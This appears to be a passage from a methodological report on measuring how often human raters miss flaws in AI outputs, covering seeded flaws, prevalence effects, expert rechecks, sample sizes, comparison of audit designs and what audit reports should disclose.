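Finding no flaws in a sample of passed outputs doesn't rule out a high miss rate. If experts recheck 300 passed outputs and find nothing wrong, as many as 1% of all passed outputs could still be flawed, which would mean about 980 missed flaws and a miss rate of 55%. After a clean sample of 1,500, the miss rate could still be as high as about 20%.

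If the experts recheck 3,000 outputs and find 18 flaws, the estimated miss rate is 43%, with an interval of roughly 31% to 54%. The estimate implies about 1,394 flaws, including 800 that reviewers found and 594 that they missed. An auditor could easily treat the miss rate as a simple proportion of 1,394 cases and get an interval of 40% to 45%. That interval is too narrow because the experts saw only 18 missed flaws, and the auditor multiplied that count by 33 to get 594.

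Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, explains this problem for document searches, where recall is the share of relevant documents found. The simple interval generally fails because people may sample the retrieved and unretrieved documents separately and at different rates. Webber sets out several alternatives, including simulations that combine the uncertainty from each group. Here the auditor knows exactly how many flaws reviewers found, so it is enough to calculate an interval for the number missed and convert both ends into miss rates.

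Sampling more heavily from suspicious items can reduce the amount of labelling needed. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) considers how online platforms could measure the errors of their moderation systems, as European law requires. In simulations with online comments, grouping items by their scores and sampling the groups at different rates reduced the labelling by up to half, but badly chosen groups gave no reduction. For human review, an auditor could group passed items by the reviewer's confidence or by an AI model's score, and use a small pilot sample to decide how many to take from each group.

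Rechecking works only if the experts find what the reviewers missed, and they may not, because some flaws are hard for everyone. Hulleman and colleagues report that when the same display appeared twice, people missed the target both times almost twice as often as they would have if the misses were independent. Suppose reviewers miss 30 of 100 flaws, and experts also miss 30% of flaws. If their misses were independent, experts would find 21 of the 30, and the auditor would estimate a miss rate of 23%. If both missed the same flaw twice as often as chance predicts, experts would find only 12, and the estimate would be 15%, half the true value. Two different people probably share fewer misses than one person looking twice, but some overlap is likely.

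The experts also face the low-prevalence effect, since perhaps one item in 170 in their sample has a flaw. Mixing in items that reviewers correctly flagged helps by raising the prevalence. The auditor can welcome that effect here because the aim is to have the experts find as many flaws as possible, not to measure how they would ordinarily perform. Adding the 800 confirmed flaws to the 3,000 passed outputs would raise the prevalence to about 22%.

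### Reporting a range

An auditor without a recheck should publish a range and state the assumption behind each end. In the worked example, the ordinary miss rate is 20% if the criterion doesn't move and 67% if it moves by the full ideal amount with equal spreads. The rates from earlier experiments give a narrower range, from 31% for the least affected professionals to 42% for laboratory volunteers. That range is more plausible, but only if reviewers of this material behave like people who search images.

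The range may be enough for a decision. If reviewers found 800 flaws in 100,000 outputs, they missed between 200 and 1,650. A company that had promised to miss no more than 150 would have broken its promise under every assumption. If it had promised to miss no more than 1,000, whether it kept the promise would depend on the shift, and it would need to recheck ordinary work to find out.

Neither end of the range is a strict limit. Without feedback, people sometimes become slightly more willing to report rare targets, so the ordinary miss rate could be below 20%. Reviewers who also searched less could miss more than 67%. The range also doesn't account for any difference between the seeds and natural flaws. If natural flaws were harder to find, and the reviewer would have caught only 70% of them at 20% prevalence, the same assumptions would give a range of 30% to 83%.

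The auditor should always publish the uncorrected hit and false alarm rates with the prevalence at which they were measured, so that a reader who prefers a different assumption can redo the correction. Sterchi and colleagues also recommend starting with these observed rates before calculating anything from them.

### Tests of corrected estimates

The best evidence for any of these methods would be a corrected miss rate that matched one measured separately at natural prevalence. The closest test comes from counting birds killed by wind turbines. Searchers don't find every carcass, so biologists place some themselves, measure how many of those the searchers find, and use the result to adjust the count of turbine deaths.

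Smallwood, Bell and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating wind turbine fatalities using integrated detection trials*, placed two bird carcasses a week at random spots around two Californian wind projects. They used body mass to predict the chance of detection, then corrected the number of placed carcasses found from each species. The corrected numbers matched the numbers placed, with a slope of 1.0, as long as they had placed enough. But searchers found no carcasses from a quarter of the 75 species.

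The test shows that a correction can recover a known total, but the researchers had placed the carcasses that made up that total. The detection rates also seem to come from those same carcasses, which makes agreement easier to achieve. The test doesn't show whether searchers would have found natural carcasses just as often if none had been placed.

Breast screening studies have compared test readings with clinical ones, but they don't provide a correction for the miss rate. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, had ten experts reread mammograms they had read earlier in the clinic. Each set of 200 included about ten cancers that the reader had found and up to ten that the reader had missed. The readers' test decisions agreed with their clinical ones almost as well as two test readings of the same images agreed with each other. The readers seemed to find more of the cancers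 in the test than in the clinic, but the difference was not significant.

That improvement may have little to do with prevalence. The researchers deliberately included many cancers that each reader had missed, and a reader who missed a cancer partly through bad luck will often find it on a second look. *The "laboratory" effect* found instead that readers performed better in the clinic. Soh and colleagues suggest that the clinic readers in that comparison benefited from computer aids that the laboratory lacked.

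We found no study of text or AI outputs that tests a corrected miss rate against one measured at natural prevalence, though one may exist. Such a test would be slow but simple. An auditor could seed one batch with flaws at 20% prevalence, use the results to predict the miss rate at 1%, and then scatter 200 similar flaws among 100,000 ordinary outputs. This would raise prevalence only from 1% to about 1.2%. The miss rate on those 200 flaws would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points, small enough to distinguish miss rates of 20%, 42% and 67%.

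## Choosing how many flaws to insert when auditing raters of AI outputs

Scattering 200 flaws among 100,000 outputs barely changes how common flaws are, but few companies can wait for 100,000 ratings before learning how many flaws their raters miss. Inserting flaws at a higher rate gives an answer sooner, but also changes the miss rate the auditor wants to measure.

### Precision and realism

If raters miss a share m of flaws, the number of seeds needed for a 95% interval of plus or minus L is about

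n = 1.96² × m × (1 − m) / L²

Malhotra and Indrayan (2010), in *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity*, divide this number by the prevalence to get the total number of cases. An auditor can divide it by the seeding rate instead. For a miss rate of 30%:

| Margin | Seeds | Outputs at a 1% seeding rate | Outputs at a 10% seeding rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±20 points | 20 | 2,000 | 200 |
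| ±10 points | 81 | 8,100 | 810 |
| ±5 points | 323 | 32,300 | 3,230 |
| ±2.5 points | 1,291 | 129,100 | 12,910 |

The formula slightly underestimates how many flaws are needed. For a margin of 5 points, the exact method used in Bujang's *An Elaboration on Sample Size Planning* (2023) requires 341 flaws instead of 323. The difference matters more in small samples. If raters miss 6 of 20 inserted flaws, the exact interval for the miss rate runs from 12% to 54%.

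Bujang advises against recruiting thousands of patients only to show that a test finds 70% of cases. Auditors can likewise start with a few inserted flaws. If raters miss 14 of the first 20, their miss rate is very probably above 45%, which may be all the company needs to know.

Inserting more flaws narrows the interval around the estimated miss rate but can bias the estimate. Suppose that 1% of outputs are naturally flawed, that raters miss 30% of flaws in ordinary work, and that z(hit rate) changes by 0.2 per unit of log odds of prevalence, as in the laboratory searches for tools. The next table shows what an auditor would find by inserting flaws at different rates into a set of 5,000 outputs.

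| Seeding rate | Seeds | Expected miss rate on seeds | Points below the ordinary rate | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 10 | 29% | 1 | ±28 points |
| 1% | 50 | 25% | 5 | ±12 points |
| 5% | 250 | 19% | 11 | ±5 points |
| 10% | 500 | 15% | 15 | ±3 points |
| 20% | 1,000 | 12% | 18 | ±2 points |

At seeding rates of 5% or more, the interval would usually exclude the true miss rate of 30%. The uncorrected estimate is most accurate at a seeding rate of about 1%, counting both random error and the error caused by raised prevalence. With 40,000 outputs, the best rate falls to about 0.5%, because a larger sample reduces only the random error. An auditor with more outputs should therefore insert flaws at a lower rate.

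### Pooling raters

Few raters see 323 seeds each, so auditors usually combine results across raters. If 20 raters see 17 seeds each, the pooled miss rate has a margin of about 5 points, while each rater's own miss rate has a margin of about 22 points.

The pooled miss rate doesn't show how raters differ. A rate of 30% could mean that every rater misses 30% of flaws, or that half miss 10% and half miss 50%. In the second case, retraining the ten weaker raters would help more than retraining all twenty. Seventeen inserted flaws per rater would be enough to notice a split that wide, but not to tell a rater who misses 25% from one who misses 35%.

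The margin of 5 points also applies only to these 20 people. If miss rates vary between raters with a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin for raters in general is about 8 points. Similarly, if all 20 raters see the same 17 flaws, the auditor has 340 answers about only 17 flaws. If miss rates vary between flaws with a standard deviation of 25 points, the choice of flaws alone adds a margin of about 12 points.

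Labelling platforms often judge individuals on even fewer items. In an example from Toloka, raters are barred if they get less than 75% of their last 10 check items right. A rater who is right 80% of the time would score below 75% on about a third of 10-item sets. If a company removes raters this way and then reports the remaining raters' scores on the same items, those good scores will be partly due to luck.

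### Four designs compared

Suppose a company has 20 raters who check 40,000 AI answers a month for factual errors. About 1% of the answers are flawed, so the company should expect about 400 natural flaws, or 20 per rater. As before, raters miss 30% of flaws in ordinary work. Writing and checking a seed takes 15 minutes, and an expert needs 5 minutes to recheck an answer. (These times are invented for the comparison.)

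| Design | Seeds | Extra work | Likely result, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One low rate: 0.5% all month | 200 | 50 hours | 27% (21–33%) |
| One high rate: 10% of 4,000 answers, then a correction | 400 | 100 hours | 15% (12–19%) before correction, about 23–30% after |
| Two rates: 1% for three weeks and 10% for one | 1,300 | 325 hours | 30% (23–38%) |
| Low rate plus rechecks: 0.5% all month, and experts recheck 4,000 passed answers | 200 | 383 hours | 27% (21–33%) on seeds, 27% (16–40%) on natural flaws |

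Inserting flaws at a single low rate is cheap, and the estimated miss rate is only about three percentage points too low. But it takes a month and doesn't measure how often raters miss kinds of flaw that nobody inserted.

Inserting flaws at a single high rate gives a result in about two working days. The corrected range comes from applying the rates of change found in professionals and laboratory volunteers to the central estimate of 15%, so it leaves out sampling error and assumes that the raters would change as those groups did. This design is most useful for detecting serious problems, because raters who miss too many flaws when one answer in ten contains an inserted flaw will probably miss even more in ordinary work.

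In the two-rate design, each rater works at the high rate in one randomly chosen week. Random assignment keeps differences between raters and changes in the AI system during the month from being mistaken for an effect of prevalence. The design uses 1,300 seeds but still gives a wider interval than the single low rate, because the auditor has to extrapolate from the two tested rates to natural prevalence. However, the company also learns how much its own raters respond to prevalence. In this example, it would estimate the change in z(hit rate) at 0.2 per unit, with an interval of about 0.1 to 0.3, and could use that estimate to correct later high-rate audits. The main danger is that raters carry habits from the high-rate week into later weeks.

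Only the design with rechecks measures how often raters miss natural flaws. Its interval for that miss rate is wide because 4,000 passed answers contain only about 11 missed flaws. A company that wants to publish its ordinary miss rate should probably pay for this design, then use the single low insertion rate to watch for changes between full audits.

### A month of low-rate seeding and rechecks

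The combined design could go as follows:

1. The auditor inserts 200 flaws at random positions, 10 per rater. Experienced prevalence rises from 1% to 1.5%, so raters meet a flaw about once every 67 answers instead of once every 100.
2. Raters catch 146 seeds and miss 54, a miss rate of 27%.
3. They also flag 685 answers without seeds. Experts check these flags and find that 291 are correct and 394 are false alarms. The false alarm rate is 1%. (These checks take another 57 hours, and every design needs something similar to measure false alarms.)
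4. Raters pass 39,115 answers without seeds. Experts recheck a random 4,000 of them and find 11 flaws, which implies that about 108 natural flaws got through.
5. The miss rate on natural flaws is 108 ÷ (291 + 108), or 27%.

Both methods estimate about 400 natural flaws. The seeds give 291 ÷ 0.73 = 399, and the rechecks give 291 + 108 = 399. Real results would rarely agree this closely, but a large disagreement would be informative. If the experts had found 30 flaws instead of 11, the miss rate on natural flaws would have been about 50%. The most likely explanation would be that the seeds were too easy, and correcting for prevalence would not fix that.

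The auditor still has to estimate what the miss rate would be without seeds. Using the rate of change from laboratory volunteers raises the 27% miss rate to about 30%, and using the lowest rate found in professionals raises it to about 29%. The choice between them matters little at a low seeding rate, but it changes the estimate by seven points after the high-rate design.

This plan would work less well for a better AI system. If only 0.2% of answers were flawed, there would be about 80 natural flaws, and 4,000 rechecks would find only two or three that raters had missed. The auditor would need to recheck far more answers or concentrate on suspicious ones.

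The plan also can't produce fair scores for individuals. A margin of error of 10 points for each rater would require about 81 seeds per person. At a seeding rate of 0.5%, each rater would have to check 16,200 answers, which would take eight months.

### Choosing and placing the seeds

The mix of inserted flaws should match the mix of natural ones, especially since Becker and colleagues found that added targets mainly help people find similar targets. Suppose raters missed 15 of 80 inserted wrong figures, 14 of 70 invented citations and 25 of 50 omissions. The overall miss rate is 27%, but the rate for omissions is 50%. If omissions make up half of natural flaws, rather than a quarter as in the inserted set, the miss rate for the natural mix is about 35%.

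Raters' confirmed flags are a poor guide to the natural mix of flaws, because they include only flaws that raters caught. The auditor should combine them with the flaws that experts find in passed answers, giving more weight to the experts' finds because experts check only a small sample of those answers.

Some common ways of choosing check items favour easy ones. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) proposes selecting questions whose answers are highly certain. That makes it fairer to hold a wrong answer against a rater, but natural flaws may be much harder to judge. *Quality Control Features*, a guide to the Potato annotation tool, describes an option that adds an item to the answer key once several annotators agree on it. If three annotators had to agree and each independently missed 30% of flaws, about 3% of flaws would enter the key as sound, and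 more would if the annotators tended to miss the same ones. Khan's *How Do You Grade the Graders?* instead describes taking the answers from doctors and other trusted staff, for a health hotline with only three annotators.

Seeds should be new and appear at random positions, since raters might notice if every twentieth output had a flaw. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) warns that workers may recognise and flag check questions drawn from a small pool. In *Un-Doubling Diffusion* (2025), check images made up about 2% of the images but had a 10% chance of appearing in each assignment, so each one appeared about five times as often as an ordinary image. An auditor who repeats seeds in a similar way could end up measuring how well raters remember them rather than how well they detect flaws.

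#### Telling raters about the audit

Hidden seeds measure raters best if the raters behave as they usually do. Khan compares the seeds to a mystery shopper, whose possible presence leads a shop assistant to treat every customer well. But if raters become more careful because any answer might be a test, the score applies only while they believe they are being tested.

One solution is to tell raters when they are hired that some of their work will always contain checks, without saying when or how many, so that being checked is part of ordinary work. Announcing an audit week could make raters try harder for that week, and announcing the seeding rate would tell them how common flaws are.

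Feedback should wait until the measurement is over, because feedback on inserted flaws teaches raters how common flaws are. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (Tseng, Stent and Maida, 2020), a Bloomberg guide, recommends giving written feedback as promptly as possible, which is sensible for training. Potato keeps results from annotators by default. Appen, a data-labelling company, lets clients hide the answers to its test questions, and workers then don't learn that those questions were tests.

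Epping and colleagues recommend using one set of check items for feedback and another, with the same prevalence of flaws as ordinary work, for measurement. If the same people see both sets at the same time, the feedback items can still influence their other answers. An auditor should therefore put enough ordinary work between the two sets for the effect of the feedback to fade.

#### Removing seeds from the data

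Companies often use ratings to train AI models. In the worked plan, raters marked 54 flawed answers as sound, so a model trained on those ratings would learn to accept the planted errors. Tseng and colleagues recommend annotation tools that let managers remove or replace erroneous annotations. Managers would also need to remove the correct ratings of seeds, because these make flaws look too common. At a seeding rate of 10%, about 11% of the training examples would be flawed instead of 1% if the seeds were left in.

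The auditor should keep a list of every altered output and remove them all before anyone uses the data. The auditor should then send the raters the original outputs, since they have seen only the altered versions. If the outputs are about to reach customers, the auditor also needs to make sure that the altered versions don't go out.

Removing the seeds doesn't undo any extra readiness to flag things that they caused in the other ratings.

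### Seeding to improve detection

Some organisations may want that effect. If a missed flaw could injure someone and a false alarm wastes only a few minutes, it could make sense to insert many flaws all the time, much as airports do with Threat Image Projection.

In the example, permanently seeding 10% of answers would lower the miss rate from 30% to about 15%, so raters would catch about 59 more of the 400 natural flaws each month. If d′ stayed fixed, the false alarm rate would rise from 1% to about 3.4%, adding roughly 950 false alarms, or 16 for each extra flaw caught. Checking these false alarms at 5 minutes each would take about 80 hours. The company would also need 4,000 seeds a month, which would take 1,000 hours to write by hand. It might be better to spend that money on a second rater for the riskiest answers.

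The resulting miss rate of 15% would describe this company's everyday work because the company, like an airport that never stops inserting threats, inserts flaws all the time. The rate would not apply to another team that inserted no flaws, or to the same raters after the company stopped inserting them.

### Current practice in data labelling

Tseng and colleagues recommend that check items, often called gold items, make up at least 5% of the work. Potato's guide gives examples with one check item for every 20 or 25 items. Khan hides 3 in each batch of 30, and Toloka calls a 30% share good and any smaller share low.

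These shares may include check items with no flaw, so they are not seeding rates. Appen's *Test Question Best Practices* advises using as many questions with the answer yes as with the answer no, and Toloka gives similar advice to discourage guessing. If raters are asked whether an output contains a flaw, following this advice makes half the check items flawed. The next table applies the advice to a case where 1% of ordinary outputs are flawed, again assuming that raters miss 30% of flaws when there are no check items.

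| Source | Share of check items | Experienced prevalence | Expected miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tseng and colleagues | 5% | 3.5% | 22% |
| Khan | 10% | 5.9% | 19% |
| Toloka | 30% | 15.7% | 13% |

A company that followed Toloka's advice could therefore measure a miss rate less than half its ordinary one. Tseng and colleagues also recommend using more check items when most of the work needs no annotation, to make sure people are paying attention. Flaws are rarest in that kind of work, and check items change prevalence most there.

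Research studies often use about one check per ten items. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) mixed 2 check questions into 20 annotations, and *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026) put one attention check into each set of ten questions. An attention check that only tells people which answer to select doesn't measure how well they find flaws, though it also doesn't make flaws more common.

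Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, showed that when each worker answers a fixed number of items, the best number of check items is roughly the square root of that total. A rater with 2,000 answers would get about 45 checks. But this rule is for combining several people's estimates of quantities such as prices, using the checks to correct each person's bias. If a rater misses 30% of flaws, an estimate of that rate from 45 flawed checks would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

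#### What organisations disclose

Public descriptions of these checks vary in detail. In *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on realistic work tasks, OpenAI says its researchers regularly checked tasks that reviewers had approved. *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a test of AI models on accounting tasks, reports that its project team re-reviewed about 5% of approved tasks and that a comparison with independent solutions found a problem in 1 of 20 tasks. With so few tasks, the true defect rate could be as high as about 25%, so the number of tasks is as important to publish as the percentage.

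*Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) examined how language-technology papers from 2018 to 2025 reported their use of human annotators. The papers that most resemble an audit of AI outputs are those in which people evaluated such outputs, and they omitted details of training and quality control more often than papers that created datasets.

### What an audit report should state

A checklist in *On the state of reporting in crowdsourcing experiments* (2021) covers how researchers chose their gold items, how often these items appeared and what score workers needed to pass. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) also urges researchers to report error rates and the numbers of annotators and validators. An audit of flaw detection needs further details, because raters reported to catch 85% of errors could be catching 70% in ordinary work. The entries below come from the worked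 plan.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Seeding rate | 0.5%: 200 seeds in 40,000 answers from 20 raters, at random positions |
| Estimated natural prevalence | About 1%: 291 confirmed flaws and an estimated 108 missed (interval 54 to 192) |
| Feedback and notice | No feedback during the month; raters knew that their work always contains checks, but not how many |
| Flaw types | Missed 15 of 80 wrong figures, 14 of 70 invented citations and 25 of 50 omissions |
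| False alarm rate | 1%: 394 of about 39,400 sound answers |
| Miss rate at each seeding rate | At 0.5%, 27% on seeds (21–33%) and 27% on natural flaws (16–40%); an estimated 29–30% with no seeds, before sampling error |
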